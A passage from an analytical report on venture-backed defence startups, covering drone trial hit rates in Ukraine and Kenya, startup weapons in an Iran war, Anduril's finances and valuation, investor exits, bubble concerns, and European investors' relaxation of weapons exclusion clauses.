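Politico also reported, citing internal German ministry information, that the HX-2 reached its target a third of the time in Ukraine. This figure probably comes from the same 14 attempts, so the two articles are probably not separate evidence. With only 14 attempts, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from Lithuania. The front is a harder place to fly, and Helsing may have improved the drone in between. The Ukrainian document mostly attributed the failures to technical faults, such as unstable video, rather than Russian air defences.

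According to Bloomberg's slides, only 25 percent of HX-2s even launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. If the 14 attempts include only drones that got into the air, the two figures imply one hit for every 11 drones the soldiers tried to launch. The slides also said that the drones lacked the AI parts needed to find targets and guide themselves. Helsing disputed the launch failures and called the source "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. The German ministry confirmed that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the slides. Helsing added that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 HX-2s.

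A DW reporter watched a Ukrainian crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The crew could not start the motor at first, then got the drone into the air but gave up when cloud made navigation difficult. They hit a truck on a later flight and showed DW the video. The unit's senior sergeant said that the HF-1 had also begun badly but now hit more than half of its targets in the area, after Helsing acted on soldiers' complaints.

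Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for anyone to judge their wartime performance. That is a reasonable objection to Die Welt's figure, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that the drone is "Ukraine-proven", as Litnarovych called it when reporting the Lithuanian result.

Stark's Virtus drone did worse at first, missing all four times in trials. The company took four drones to Kenya but used only two, and two people told the Financial Times that it refused to let soldiers fly them. A battery caught fire in both trials. Uwe Horstmann, Stark's chief executive, had said in a television interview that feedback put Virtus "among the absolute top performers". Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said in December 2025 that both companies' drones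 had hit more than 90 percent of the time in recent tests. He evidently meant different tests from those Virtus failed, but the report does not give the number of shots.

Germany signed contracts with both companies in February 2026. The live-fire tests in November checked whether the drones could reliably hit a target and whether the warhead then exploded properly. Virtus passed, which was a real improvement, but the armed forces had still not finished qualifying either drone for use.

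### Startup weapons in the Iran war

The best official evidence that a venture-backed weapon has worked in combat is for Saronic's Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat that can carry 1,000 pounds. On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs hit the Bandar Abbas naval base, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). It was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. DefenseScoop (2026) identified Saronic as the maker, and the company confirmed it. Central Command had an interest in publicising a success, and three hits in one raid are too few to show how reliable the boats are.

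The LUCAS drone was in the first wave of strikes in February, but Central Command would not tell DefenseScoop how many it had used. Pentagon leaders have called the drone indispensable without publishing a hit rate. LUCAS is also an awkward example for the venture industry because SpektreWorks, the Arizona company that makes it, did not raise any of the year's largest rounds, and the drone was originally meant to imitate a Shahed in training.

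There is even less evidence about defensive systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran war speeds tie-up between tech start-ups and US military* quotes Anduril's president, Matt Steckman, as saying in March that the company supplied "one of the main defense systems" against Shaheds. He may be right, but a count of drones shot down would be better evidence than the seller's description. DT Next reports that the military also deployed Merops, a system that uses drones to stop other drones. It also reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, many of them from a list produced by Palantir's Maven software. This shows that commanders relied on the software, but not how often the targets it listed were correct.

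### When failure is a normal cost

Stark told the Financial Times that it had "crashed a hundred times" and that this was how it developed its drones. Many people in the industry agree with this approach. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* drew on conversations with more than a dozen people who knew about the exercise in Kenya, and even Stark's competitors defended it. Samuel Burrell, a partner in a venture fund that does not back Stark, said, "If you're not failing, you're not going fast enough." Burrell and the competitors have an interest in defending Stark, since doubts about one drone startup can make customers and investors wary of the rest.

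Some products support the argument. Virtus went from four misses to passing live-fire tests in about a year, and the HF-1 improved while soldiers were using it. The German company Quantum Systems publicly admitted that its Vector reconnaissance drone had problems in Ukraine, fixed them and became one of the leading foreign suppliers there, according to Resilience Media. An established contractor might have had similar failures at a private test site, where no journalist would hear of them.

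Crashes also cost less for some products than for others. An army expects to lose a one-way attack drone on its first mission, so losing a $35,000 one in a test is worth the money if the test reveals a fault. Crashing a V-BAT is a bigger loss because it costs nearly 30 times as much and is meant to return from its missions.

The argument depends on companies learning from their failures, which they could show by publishing the number of flights and failures for each version of a product. Anduril gave flight hours without results, and Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the HX-2's hit rate. The argument is much weaker once a company sells its product as finished. Anduril described Altius as ready for battle before the Florida crashes, and a customer who believed that had not agreed to test an unfinished product.

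Shield AI's safety record is harder to excuse. The propeller of one of its V-BAT drones partly severed a US Navy official's fingers in a test. The company then added new landing gear and warning stickers, and Ryan Tseng, its chief executive at the time, called the aircraft "radically better". In May 2026 a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official during training. Shield AI blamed a breach of safety procedures, but Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault.

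Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges that the company falsified crash reports to help win contracts and fired him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If they are true, fast development does not excuse it, because customers could not have accepted a risk that the company hid from them.

Soldiers bear the greatest risk when companies exaggerate. Ukrainian troops told Resilience Media that they may have to choose between equipment they know works about 80 percent of the time and something new. If the new equipment is worse, they said, people can die. Nicholas Nelson, a partner at the investment firm Archangel, thinks the industry should be "a lot less forgiving" of poor performance in defence than in other fields.

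The Pentagon seems willing to tolerate a lot of failure. Shield AI plans to use the V-BAT's flight controls in the X-BAT, an uncrewed jet that it expects to cost about $30 million. Asked whether this was a concern, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the department had a mandate to "embrace risk, break things" and deliver quickly. Germany has tried to limit the risk in its contracts with Helsing and Stark, which let development, testing and preparation for service overlap but set out the conditions under which the army can stop.

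## Revenue, valuations and returns to investors

Many of the newer defence companies promise investors a different business model from a prime contractor's. They pay for development with investors' money, sell the finished product at a fixed price and keep the margin. Anduril is the main test of this model, and its valuation tripled between June 2025 and October 2026. Its investors have made large gains on paper but, as far as is publicly known, have received little cash.

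### Paying for development and keeping the margin

Suppose a drone costs $100 million to develop and $60,000 to build. Under a cost-plus contract with a 10 percent fee, a company earns $10 million for development and $6,000 on each drone. A company that pays for development itself and charges $100,000 per drone earns $40,000 on each, but it has to sell 2,500 to recover the development cost.

| Drones sold | Profit on cost-plus terms | Profit if the company pays for development |
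|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | Loss of $100 million |
| 1,000 | $16 million | Loss of $60 million |
| 2,500 | $25 million | Nothing |
| 5,000 | $40 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | $70 million | $300 million |

Prime contractors expect margins of 7 to 12 percent on cost-plus work, according to *Anduril Industries* (Harrison and Maini, 2026), a research report from the investment firm Contrary, which owns shares in Anduril. Anduril's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 38 percent in 2025. The company expects 36 percent in 2026 and 40 percent by 2030.

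A company also gains more from efficiency when it sells at a fixed price. If engineers cut the cost of building each drone by $10,000, a company that set its own price keeps all of the saving, whereas on cost-plus terms it would lose $1,000 of its fee.

The government does not automatically save money this way. It would pay $500 million for 5,000 drones at the fixed price and $440 million on cost-plus terms. But if the company could build each drone for $40,000, it could charge $80,000, make the same profit as before and save the government $40 million compared with cost-plus. The government also pays nothing for a drone it decides not to buy.

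If nobody buys the drone, the shareholders lose the $100 million. If the company is sold cheaply, founders and employees may lose money first, because venture funds usually have first claim on the proceeds. A company with a dozen products can survive one such failure, which would probably put a company with only one product out of business.

Boeing lost $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker and Northrop Grumman lost $1.6 billion on the B-21 bomber under fixed-price contracts, and both have since said that they will turn down such contracts, according to Harrison and Maini. But those companies had agreed to a price before they finished developing the aircraft. A company that sells a finished product has a much better idea of what it costs to build. Its bigger risk is that nobody orders the product, which was not a risk for Boeing because the Air Force had already chosen its tanker.

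Anduril sometimes departs from the model. It takes some cost-plus work, and in 2025 the Army gave it $99.6 million to develop a prototype command system and $159 million for a night vision and mixed reality system. Even so, Anduril spent more than 60 percent of its 2025 revenue on research and development, while established contractors spend less than 10 percent.

That spending explains most of Anduril's losses. A 38 percent gross margin on revenue of $2.2 billion left about $840 million, while research and development cost at least $1.3 billion. The operating loss for the year was about $800 million. According to The Information's *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses*, which drew on confidential figures Anduril gave to prospective investors, the company expected revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026, an operating loss of $1.2 billion and no profit until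 2030. It was using an adjusted measure of profit that excludes interest, tax and depreciation, so a company with large factories could report a profit on this measure while still losing money.

Anduril has grown faster than outsiders expected and spent more than it planned. One estimate in March 2024 was that its revenue would reach $1 billion by 2026, but it reached that level in 2024. In 2022 the company told investors that it would use up $2 billion between 2021 and 2026. Its operating losses for 2025 and 2026 alone should total about that much.

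Public accounts exist for only part of Anduril's business. Its Australian subsidiary, which makes the Ghost Shark uncrewed submarine, nearly doubled its revenue to A$213.3 million in 2025, but its profit after tax fell by 65 percent to A$3.6 million, according to Capital Brief (2026). A subsidiary's profit depends partly on what its parent charges it, so these accounts are a poor guide to Anduril as a whole.

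### Why factories absorb so much capital

To make drones by the thousand, a startup needs a factory, and it usually has to start building one before the orders arrive. Anduril has committed $1 billion of its own money to Arsenal-1, a plant near Columbus, Ohio, which is more than its gross profit for 2025. The finished plant would cover 5 million square feet and employ 4,000 people at an average salary of $132,000, or about $530 million a year in pay.

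Anduril began making Fury, its uncrewed jet, at its Arsenal-1 factory in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, and wants to build 50 a year there. But the full plan runs to 2035, by which time a fund that invested in 2025 will have reached the end of its normal ten-year life.

Anduril argues that the ability to produce weapons quickly is valuable in itself. In a January 2026 letter to investors, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, complained that American contractors measure production "in dozens or hundreds per year, not thousands", as Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported. The missile shortage caused by the war with Iran supports his argument. But a government can want spare capacity without paying for it, and an idle factory still costs its owner money.

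Anduril tries to reduce this risk by designing Arsenal-1 to make any of its products. If the Air Force orders fewer jets, the company could in principle use the space for missiles. It also aims to use commercially available parts and materials in 90 percent of its products, so that it needs less specialised machinery.

Other companies are spending heavily on production too. Saronic will put money from its $1.75 billion round into Port Alpha, a shipyard for uncrewed vessels. PitchBook counted $4.7 billion of manufacturing-focused defence investment in 2025, up from $2.6 billion the year before, according to Defense News. The 2025 money went into 39 deals averaging about $120 million, more than twice the average for all defence deals that year.

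Anduril had $2 billion in cash at the end of 2025, and its forecast loss for 2026 would have used up more than half of it. In May 2026 it raised another $5 billion, which it said would pay for manufacturing capacity, research and infrastructure (Page, 2026, *Anduril raises $5B at $61B valuation in biggest defence tech deal*). A company that pays for its own development and factories has to keep selling shares to investors until its sales cover the cost.

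### From $30.5 billion to $90 billion

In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Founders Fund put in $1 billion, the largest cheque it had ever written, according to *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* (Mathews, 2025). A round in May 2026, led by Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, doubled the valuation to $61 billion. In October an offer to buy employees' shares at $94.80 each valued the company at about $90 billion.

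These valuations are about 14, 28 and 41 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. The rising multiples can overstate the growth in investors' optimism because they compare every valuation with the same year's revenue, while the company was doubling in size. The table also compares each valuation with revenue in the last full year before it and in the year it was set. The 2026 revenue is Anduril's forecast.

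| Date | Valuation | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of the previous year's revenue | Multiple of the same year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $14 billion | 6 | 28 | 14 |
| June 2025 | $30.5 billion | 14 | 31 | 14 |
| May 2026 | $61 billion | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| October 2026 | $90 billion | 41 | 41 | 21 |

Until May 2026, Anduril's valuation rose almost exactly in line with its revenue. Investors valued the company at about 14 times that year's revenue in three consecutive funding rounds. The October price was the first to rise well ahead of revenue, unless Anduril is now exceeding its revenue forecast.

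The October figure is also weaker evidence of Anduril's worth. The offer covered at most $1.3 billion of shares, or about 1.4 percent of the company, and Anduril did not have to persuade anyone to finance its losses at that price. But the implied valuation was in line with the roughly $100 billion that Anduril had discussed with investors in July. According to Jeans and Wang, one idea was for investors to also promise money for a second round at a higher price within a year, perhaps on condition that Anduril met financial targets. Anduril said it had made no decision.

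Shares in prime contractors are far cheaper relative to their sales. In April 2026 they ranged from 1.7 times revenue for Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics to 2.8 times for RTX, according to Harrison and Maini. Because these multiples use expected revenue over the following 12 months, the closest comparison for Anduril in October is 21, not 41. At $90 billion, Anduril was worth more than Northrop Grumman had been in April.

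### What an investor at $61 billion needs

An investor who bought Anduril shares at the $61 billion valuation would triple their money if the company were worth $183 billion and had issued no more shares. At a valuation of ten times revenue, Anduril would need annual sales of $18.3 billion. To reach that by 2031, its revenue would have to grow by about 42 percent a year from its 2025 level.

If Anduril's revenue reaches $4.3 billion in 2026, it will need to grow about 34 percent a year for the next five years to reach $18.3 billion. Revenue has been growing much faster than that, roughly doubling in both 2024 and 2025. The target equals about a quarter of the more than $70 billion that the Trump administration asked Congress to provide for military drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal 2027. It is very ambitious, but a company with several large programmes and foreign customers could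 conceivably reach it.

The multiple is the harder assumption to defend. The table shows the sales Anduril would need in 2031 to be worth $183 billion at lower multiples.

| Value as a multiple of revenue | Sales needed | Growth needed each year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Lockheed Martin, April 2026) | $108 billion | 91 percent |
| 2.8 (RTX, April 2026) | $65 billion | 76 percent |
| 4 | $46 billion | 66 percent |
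| 10 | $18.3 billion | 42 percent |

To justify its valuation at Lockheed's multiple of sales, Anduril would need sales equal to about four-fifths of the Pentagon contracts that the five largest contractors together won in fiscal 2024. It could not plausibly grow fast enough to reach that level by 2031.

Better margins would justify valuing Anduril at a higher multiple of sales than Lockheed, though probably not at ten times sales. If a prime contractor keeps 10 percent of its sales as operating profit, Anduril eventually keeps 20 percent, and investors pay 20 times operating profit for both, the prime contractor is worth twice its sales and Anduril four times. To be worth ten times its sales, Anduril would need much higher margins, or investors in 2031 would still have to expect years of rapid growth.

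Palantir is the main reason to think defence technology startups might produce good returns for investors. In August 2026 it was worth more than $400 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined, according to *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026). But Palantir sells software, while Anduril spends more than 60% of its revenue on making and delivering its products.

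Anduril will almost certainly issue more shares before 2031, so its valuation would have to more than triple for the May 2026 investor to triple their money. If new investors end up with 20 percent of the company, it would have to be worth about $229 billion. For someone who paid the October price to triple their money, it would have to be worth $270 billion even without new shares. At a valuation of ten times revenue, Anduril would then need $27 billion in sales, or growth of about 52 percent a year from 2025.

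### Have investors been paid?

PitchBook counted $54.4 billion of venture exits in defence technology in 2025, three times the $18.2 billion of 2024. Most were acquisitions. More than a third of the 2025 total came from one deal that had little to do with defence, which weakens the total as evidence that investors are finally getting their money back.

The deal was between Nvidia and Groq, a startup that makes chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its executives, while Groq remained independent under a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Alex Davis, whose firm had led Groq's latest funding round, told CNBC that Nvidia was paying $20 billion in cash (Sun, 2025). Defense News mistakenly called the deal a €20 billion purchase of the company.

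Groq's shareholders were to receive large payouts even though they kept their shares, according to *Groq shareholders to receive payouts from $20 billion Nvidia licensing deal*, a summary of an Axios report. For a venture fund, that is as good as an exit, so PitchBook had reason to count the deal as one. But the deal is not evidence that selling to armed forces can repay a fund. Nvidia wanted the chip designs for its own products, and PitchBook counts Groq as defence technology only because it defines the category so broadly.

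Without Groq, the total is $34.4 billion, still almost twice that of 2024. The number of defence exits across NATO and allied countries also rose, to 21 in 2025 from an average of eight a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Nexithon Technologies. Yet Nexithon says the European market is in its worst exit drought ever. That is hard to reconcile with a count that more than doubled, although Nexithon also expects the value of exits to fall in 2026.

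The NatSec100 rankings name individual companies, so they give a clearer picture than these totals. Pickard traced the 216 companies ranked since 2023. By mid-2026, 100 were on the current list. Of the 116 that had dropped off, 11 had been acquired, about 13 had gone public, and most of the rest were still operating as private companies. About one in nine of the 216 had therefore produced an exit, even though the list is limited to the companies with the most momentum.

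The proceeds were very uneven. The largest acquisition was ServiceNow's purchase of Armis, a cybersecurity company, for $7.75 billion in 2026. The average price was about $1.2 billion, which implies a total of roughly $13 billion, more than half of it from Armis. The median was less than $400 million. The average, total and median are probably somewhat too low because Pickard recorded undisclosed prices as zero. In 2025 alone, investors put nearly $40 billion into the companies on the current list, excluding OpenAI, according to The Information's *Defense Tech Grows Up*.

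By Pickard's figures, the average stock market listing raised $683 million, and the largest, by the electric aircraft maker BETA Technologies, raised $1.01 billion. These sums are mostly new investment, not a return to earlier investors, because a company that lists usually sells new shares and keeps the money. Earlier investors can then sell their own shares at the market price. Pickard, who works for a venture firm, thinks the market for new listings is "wide open".

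The biggest successes are Palantir and SpaceX, which Founders Fund backed before Anduril existed. Palantir's early investors have been able to sell their shares since 2020, and SpaceX went public in June 2026. Both must have produced enormous gains for early investors. SpaceX earns much of its money from civilian customers, so Palantir is the only clear case of a startup that began by serving intelligence agencies and armies and made its investors very rich.

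Anduril's investors are still waiting for a cash return, though some funds may have sold shares privately without announcing it. The company had raised about $11.4 billion by May 2026, including that month's round. The $1 billion that Founders Fund invested in June 2025 would be worth about $2.7 billion at the price of the October share offer, after allowing for the shares Anduril issued in May. Because that offer was for employees, the funds could record a higher value in their accounts but received no cash.

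A stock market listing would let the remaining shareholders sell. Schimpf told CNBC in July that Anduril was in no hurry to list, and in October he said that the employee sale let people cash in without being distracted by a moving share price, according to Dina. Fortune (2026) reported that Trae Stephens hoped in June for a listing within the next couple of years. Until then, the gain depends on the price the most recent buyers paid for a small number of shares.

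### The argument about a bubble

Two of Anduril's founders think parts of the market are overpriced. Schimpf said in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble" and that roughly 90 percent of the returns in a fashionable market go to the top two companies. Stephens told Lazarus that almost every mid-stage defence company was trading at 50, 100 or 200 times revenue, which he called "completely disconnected from reality". He thinks investors are pricing the sector as if it will produce 20 Andurils.

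Stephens, who is also a partner at Founders Fund, blames the amount of venture capital available. Funds compete for the best deals, he told Garfinkle, and the easiest way to win is to offer a higher price. If the startup is later spending millions of dollars a month and still has no production contract, it has to accept a lower valuation, find a buyer or close. He expects many founders, out of pride, to refuse any offer below their last valuation until the company fails.

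An example shows how much growth these prices require. Suppose a startup has revenue of $10 million and investors value it at 50 times that, or $500 million. Over five years its revenue grows tenfold to $100 million, an excellent result. If buyers then pay 2.5 times revenue, as they do for established defence companies, the startup is worth $250 million and its investors have lost half their money. If buyers pay ten times revenue, it is worth $1 billion and the investors have doubled their money. At 2.5 times revenue, the startup's revenue would have to grow twentyfold, to $200 million, for it to be worth its original $500 million.

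Stephens and Schimpf have something to gain from saying this. Anduril competes with other startups for engineers, contracts and capital, and it may want to buy some of them cheaply. In October its own valuation was 41 times the previous year's revenue, not far below the multiple of 50 that Stephens had criticised. However, Anduril has production contracts and revenue that doubles every year, while most of the companies he was criticising have neither.

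At a conference in November, the investor Mina Faltas of Washington Harbour Partners said the market reminded him of 2021, the peak before the last slump, because investors who had lost interest in business software were moving into defence without knowing much about it. According to Garfinkle, Aidan Madigan-Curtis of the venture firm Eclipse complained about "tourist investors" who care more about who invested in a company's last round than about what the company can do.

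FitzGerald sees two separate markets, in which companies with production contracts can raise large sums, while those that depend on prototypes and trials are running out of time. Government auditors found that 14 percent of 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit made between 2016 and 2023 had led to production. The rate was 51 percent for finished prototypes, so the overall rate is low partly because some work was still under way. But a company that finishes a prototype still has only about an even chance of getting a production order, which may be small.

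FitzGerald also doubts that a collapse would be easy to see. Funds do not advertise their failures, and no public body would have to investigate, because most of the money at risk is private. A company in trouble can cut staff, sell itself for an undisclosed sum or stop raising money. Pickard found that most companies that left the NatSec100 are still in business, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a company can survive for years and still be worth much less than its investors paid.

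Ali Javaheri, the PitchBook analyst, says it is too early to call the market a bubble. He argues that people who worry about one are still thinking of the old way the Pentagon bought technology, and that the effects of Hegseth's changes are not yet clear. If the Pentagon does start buying quickly and in volume, today's valuations could turn out to be reasonable. However, Javaheri considers battlefield AI and drones overcrowded.

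Some investors give a more practical justification. Morgan Hitzig of Overmatch Ventures told Garfinkle that a defence company must spend heavily at the start, but that selling can become extremely efficient once the military has adopted the product. Aaron Jacobson of NEA, another venture firm, said that 10 or 15 years ago nobody could be confident that a defence startup would succeed, and that Palantir and Anduril have since shown it is possible.

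These replies are more convincing for the sector as a whole than for the typical company. Faster purchasing would increase total orders, but a few companies already win most of the orders that go to startups, and the armed forces have little reason to keep ten suppliers of similar drones in business. Paying 100 times revenue for a mid-stage startup makes sense only if that company becomes one of the winners. Jacobson's two examples also fit Schimpf's claim that most of the returns go to the top two.

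A bubble could still leave the military better off. Garfinkle notes that money invested because of the hype could pay for useful technology even if investors never get it back. But heavy losses could also hurt the military by putting investors off defence for years, including those who would have financed the better companies.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, in the first serious test of investors' enthusiasm since the boom began. The effect on defence startups was not yet measurable in early December. PitchBook's record total of $37.9 billion covers July to September, before the worst of the fall. Anduril's offer to its employees opened on 13 October, so its price is weak evidence of what investors would have paid a month later.

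On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia under pressure from its board. Garfinkle reported that AI startups were the most exposed, but that private markets in general were unsettled, including the deep technology investments now moving into defence.

Some defence companies were still raising money on good terms in November. Nominal, an American defence technology company, tripled its valuation to $3 billion with a $240 million round that Page reported on 9 November. Onodrim raised $300 million in the same week to buy smaller defence companies. But investors usually agree a price weeks before a company announces a round, so both deals may reflect investor sentiment in early autumn.

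If AI share prices fall, the companies in PitchBook's broad count that rent out computing power or make AI chips are likely to suffer first, because they have the same customers as the rest of the AI industry. A drone maker's orders depend on military budgets, which share prices do not directly affect. The drone maker would still suffer if its investors had lost money on AI and had less to invest, or if lower share prices made listed companies less able to buy startups. Companies that need another funding round before their first production contract are most at risk.

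## Investors' bans on weapons and the arguments for lifting them

In the 2010s, some venture funds could not back weapons startups, even if they expected a profit, because their contracts with their own investors prohibited it. These exclusion clauses mattered most in Europe, where public institutions are among the main backers of venture funds. Since 2024, several of those institutions have relaxed their rules. Investors and founders have also begun to argue publicly that financing weapons is morally right as well as profitable.

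### How a ban works

A limited partner normally asks for a ban before it commits money, and the fund manager accepts it by signing the fund's agreement. Decile Group's *Cornerstone Agreement* (2023), a template for American funds, lists alcohol, gambling, weapons and real estate among the options under "Prohibited Sectors". The parties keep the words they want and delete the rest. A single word can be disputed in many ways, such as over whether "weapons" includes a surveillance drone.

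In its *Guidelines on the EIF Restricted Sectors* (2010), the European Investment Fund (EIF), a public body that invests in venture funds, ruled out financing the "production of and trade in weapons and ammunition of any kind", except as part of an explicit EU policy. The EIF asked fund managers to promise to comply, and it could consider withdrawing its support if they did not. A company fell under the ban if weapons were essential to its economic success, which the EIF judged by measures such as their share of revenue. An electronics company that earned a little from missile parts could therefore fall outside the ban.

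Banks that lend with EIF support pass the clause on to their customers. ProCredit Bank's *Restricted Sectors*, a list for borrowers in Bosnia and Herzegovina, repeats the 2010 wording.

A limited partner can also ask for a side letter, which the law firm Cooley describes as a separate agreement that changes the fund's main terms for one investor. Some agreements let an investor sit out a single deal. In a sample clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Excused Limited Partners Clause in Contracts*, the investor has five business days after a request for money to certify that taking part would probably cause it serious harm.

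A weapons ban in a fund's main agreement lets one cautious investor decide for all the others. Suppose a church endowment supplies €10 million of a €100 million fund, and the manager wants to put €5 million into a missile maker. The ban would prevent the fund from investing. If the endowment instead had only the right to sit out, the other investors could cover its €500,000 share and the deal could go ahead.

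A startup blocked by such a ban can look for another fund or present itself as dual-use. *VCs and LPs should stop kidding themselves about ‘dual use’ defence tech* (Sraders, 2024) describes weapons bans as standard in fund agreements and reports that most investors who were excited about defence would back only dual-use companies. Christian Saller of HV Capital, a German venture firm, told Sraders that most firms avoid renegotiating their agreements because it is so complicated. HV owns shares in Quantum Systems, which makes reconnaissance drones that armies use. Saller was legally and ethically comfortable with the investment because the drones are unarmed.

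Sraders calls the dual-use label "a bit of a cop-out", since nearly all of these products could help to hurt people. An unarmed reconnaissance drone, for example, can find targets for artillery. The distinction between armed and unarmed products is easy to write into a contract, but it is a poor guide to how an army uses them.

Many institutions at first excluded only "controversial" weapons, a category that usually includes cluster bombs and landmines, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Defense of Europe as a Responsible Investment* (2025). They later came to avoid arms makers in general, partly because their clients disliked the trade. The law firm Weil's briefing *Navigating Defence and Responsible Investment* (2025) also lists practical worries, such as the risk of bribery and the difficulty of knowing who would end up using the equipment.

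### What Europe's public lenders now allow

The European Investment Bank (EIB) belongs to the EU's member states and is a major source of the EIF's money. In April 2024 it still could not directly finance arms or ammunition, and any dual-use product it financed had to be mainly civilian, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. *Responsible Investing in Defence, Security and Resilience* (Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham, 2025) explains that in practice a company had to expect more than half of its revenue from civilian uses. Fourteen European prime ministers had asked the bank in March 2024 to reconsider its policy, and it dropped the revenue test that year, so a company that expected 40 percent of its revenue from civilian uses became eligible.

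By May 2025 the European Investment Bank (EIB) was also financing "purely military projects", such as drone production. Its president, Nadia Calviño, called this "unfortunate" because the EU is a peace project, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Peace project’ bank EIB now funding war drones* (2025). The bank provided more than €4 billion for security and defence in 2025, four times as much as the year before, European Newsroom (2026) reports. That was about 5 percent of its financing in the EU, a level it had not planned to reach until 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

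The European Investment Bank's *EIB Group excluded activities* (2026) still bars financing for weapons and ammunition and, outside the EU, for all military and police equipment. A weapons maker can borrow for other purposes if the bank's money does not support the weapons. But such a loan can still free up the company's own money for weapons. If a company borrows €50 million for a radar factory that it would have built anyway, it has €50 million of its own left over for missiles.

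The European Investment Fund (EIF) has loosened its ban further than its parent, the EIB. In an interview that BeBeez reposted from Sifted, the fund's chief executive, Marjut Falkstedt, said that it had "never been able to invest in weapons and ammunition", though it could finance everything around them. Since 8 April 2026, the EIF's *Implementation of the EIB Group excluded activities list for intermediated equity investments* (2026) has allowed a venture fund that specialises in security and defence to put up to a third of its invested capital into companies involved in weapons, if those companies are in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland.

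A defence fund that invests €120 million can therefore put up to €40 million into companies with any weapons business, however small. The other €80 million has to go to companies with none. A fund that wants to back only weapons makers still cannot take the EIF's money. These rules also bar EIF-backed defence funds from investing in military equipment makers in Britain or Ukraine, although Ukraine has more experience of making cheap military drones than any EU country.

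Slides on the EIF's earlier defence programme suggest how it can reconcile the new rule with the ban on weapons. That programme limited the EIF's stake to 25 percent of a fund, or 50 percent under certain conditions (European Investment Fund). If the same limits apply, other investors supply at least half of a fund's money, and no more than a third of the fund goes to weapons companies. The EIF can then argue that its own share paid for the fund's other investments, though this makes no difference to a startup that the fund backs.

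The NATO Innovation Fund has no general ban on conventional weapons. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) excludes companies whose main activity is making or trading weapons that international law prohibits, and gives cluster bombs, anti-personnel mines and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as examples. Listing nuclear weapons is odd, because NATO relies on nuclear deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. The fund also excludes tobacco, gambling and Arctic drilling.

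The NATO Innovation Fund's investment strategy would rule out most weapons makers even without its list of bans. Its *Article 8 SFDR website sustainability-related disclosures* (2026) describes the startups the fund looks for as "primarily geared for commercial markets", with possible uses in defence. The table applies the three institutions' published rules to some imaginary products.

| Product | EIB loan | Defence fund with EIF money | NATO Innovation Fund |
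|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, mainly for farmers but also for EU armies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unarmed surveillance drone from France, for EU armies only | Allowed | Allowed | Outside its stated focus |
| Loitering munition from Germany | Banned | Allowed within the one-third limit | Outside its stated focus |
| Military drone from Ukraine | Banned | Banned | Outside its stated focus |

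Other European investors have also become more open to military work. In March 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large private asset manager, lifted restrictions on military equipment in most of its mutual funds that promote environmental or social goals. It also removed a ban on nuclear weapons work permitted by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allianz Global Investors to Drop Weapons Ban for Some ESG Funds* (2025). In June 2026 the European Innovation Council, an EU agency that had been limited to civilian projects, started a €100 million scheme for defence startups (Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* (2026)).

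### Did American funds remove their bans?

No public amendment or investor letter appears to show a named American venture fund deleting its weapons clause, though people often claim that American funds have done this too. Fund agreements are confidential, so the lack of public documents is weak evidence against the claim.

Many of the leading American funds may have had no weapons ban to remove. Founders Fund backed Anduril in 2017, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both Anduril and Shield AI by early 2020, so any terms these firms had signed must have allowed it. According to a copy of Weil's briefing on Mondaq, several large European limited partners were changing their policies in late 2025, while some American ones had been investing in defence "for some time".

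Limited partners at a 2026 industry conference reported few ESG restrictions on investing in defence technology, according to Venture Capital Journal's *LPs say they are mostly clear of ESG restrictions on defense tech* (2026). This suggests that bans are uncommon now, but it does not show how common they were before.

The best-documented North American case is that of the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state-owned bank that has committed more than C$1 billion to funds run by 59 venture firms. The bank wrote to fund managers offering to "alleviate" the defence restrictions in their agreements, according to BetaKit's *BDC tells VCs it's willing to lift restrictions on defence investing*, which draws on a copy of the letter. Managers may now back companies that sell military products to Canada or its allies, but they have to investigate those companies more thoroughly and help the bank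 design a way to report on them. In the letter, the bank also confirms that the restrictions had kept some funds out of defence.

### The argument from deterrence

The moral case for investing is that democracies need to deter attack, deterrence depends on better technology, and startups can supply that technology faster than established contractors. Supporters conclude that investing in these startups is permissible and perhaps even a duty. They seldom set the argument out so formally, but each step has well-known advocates.

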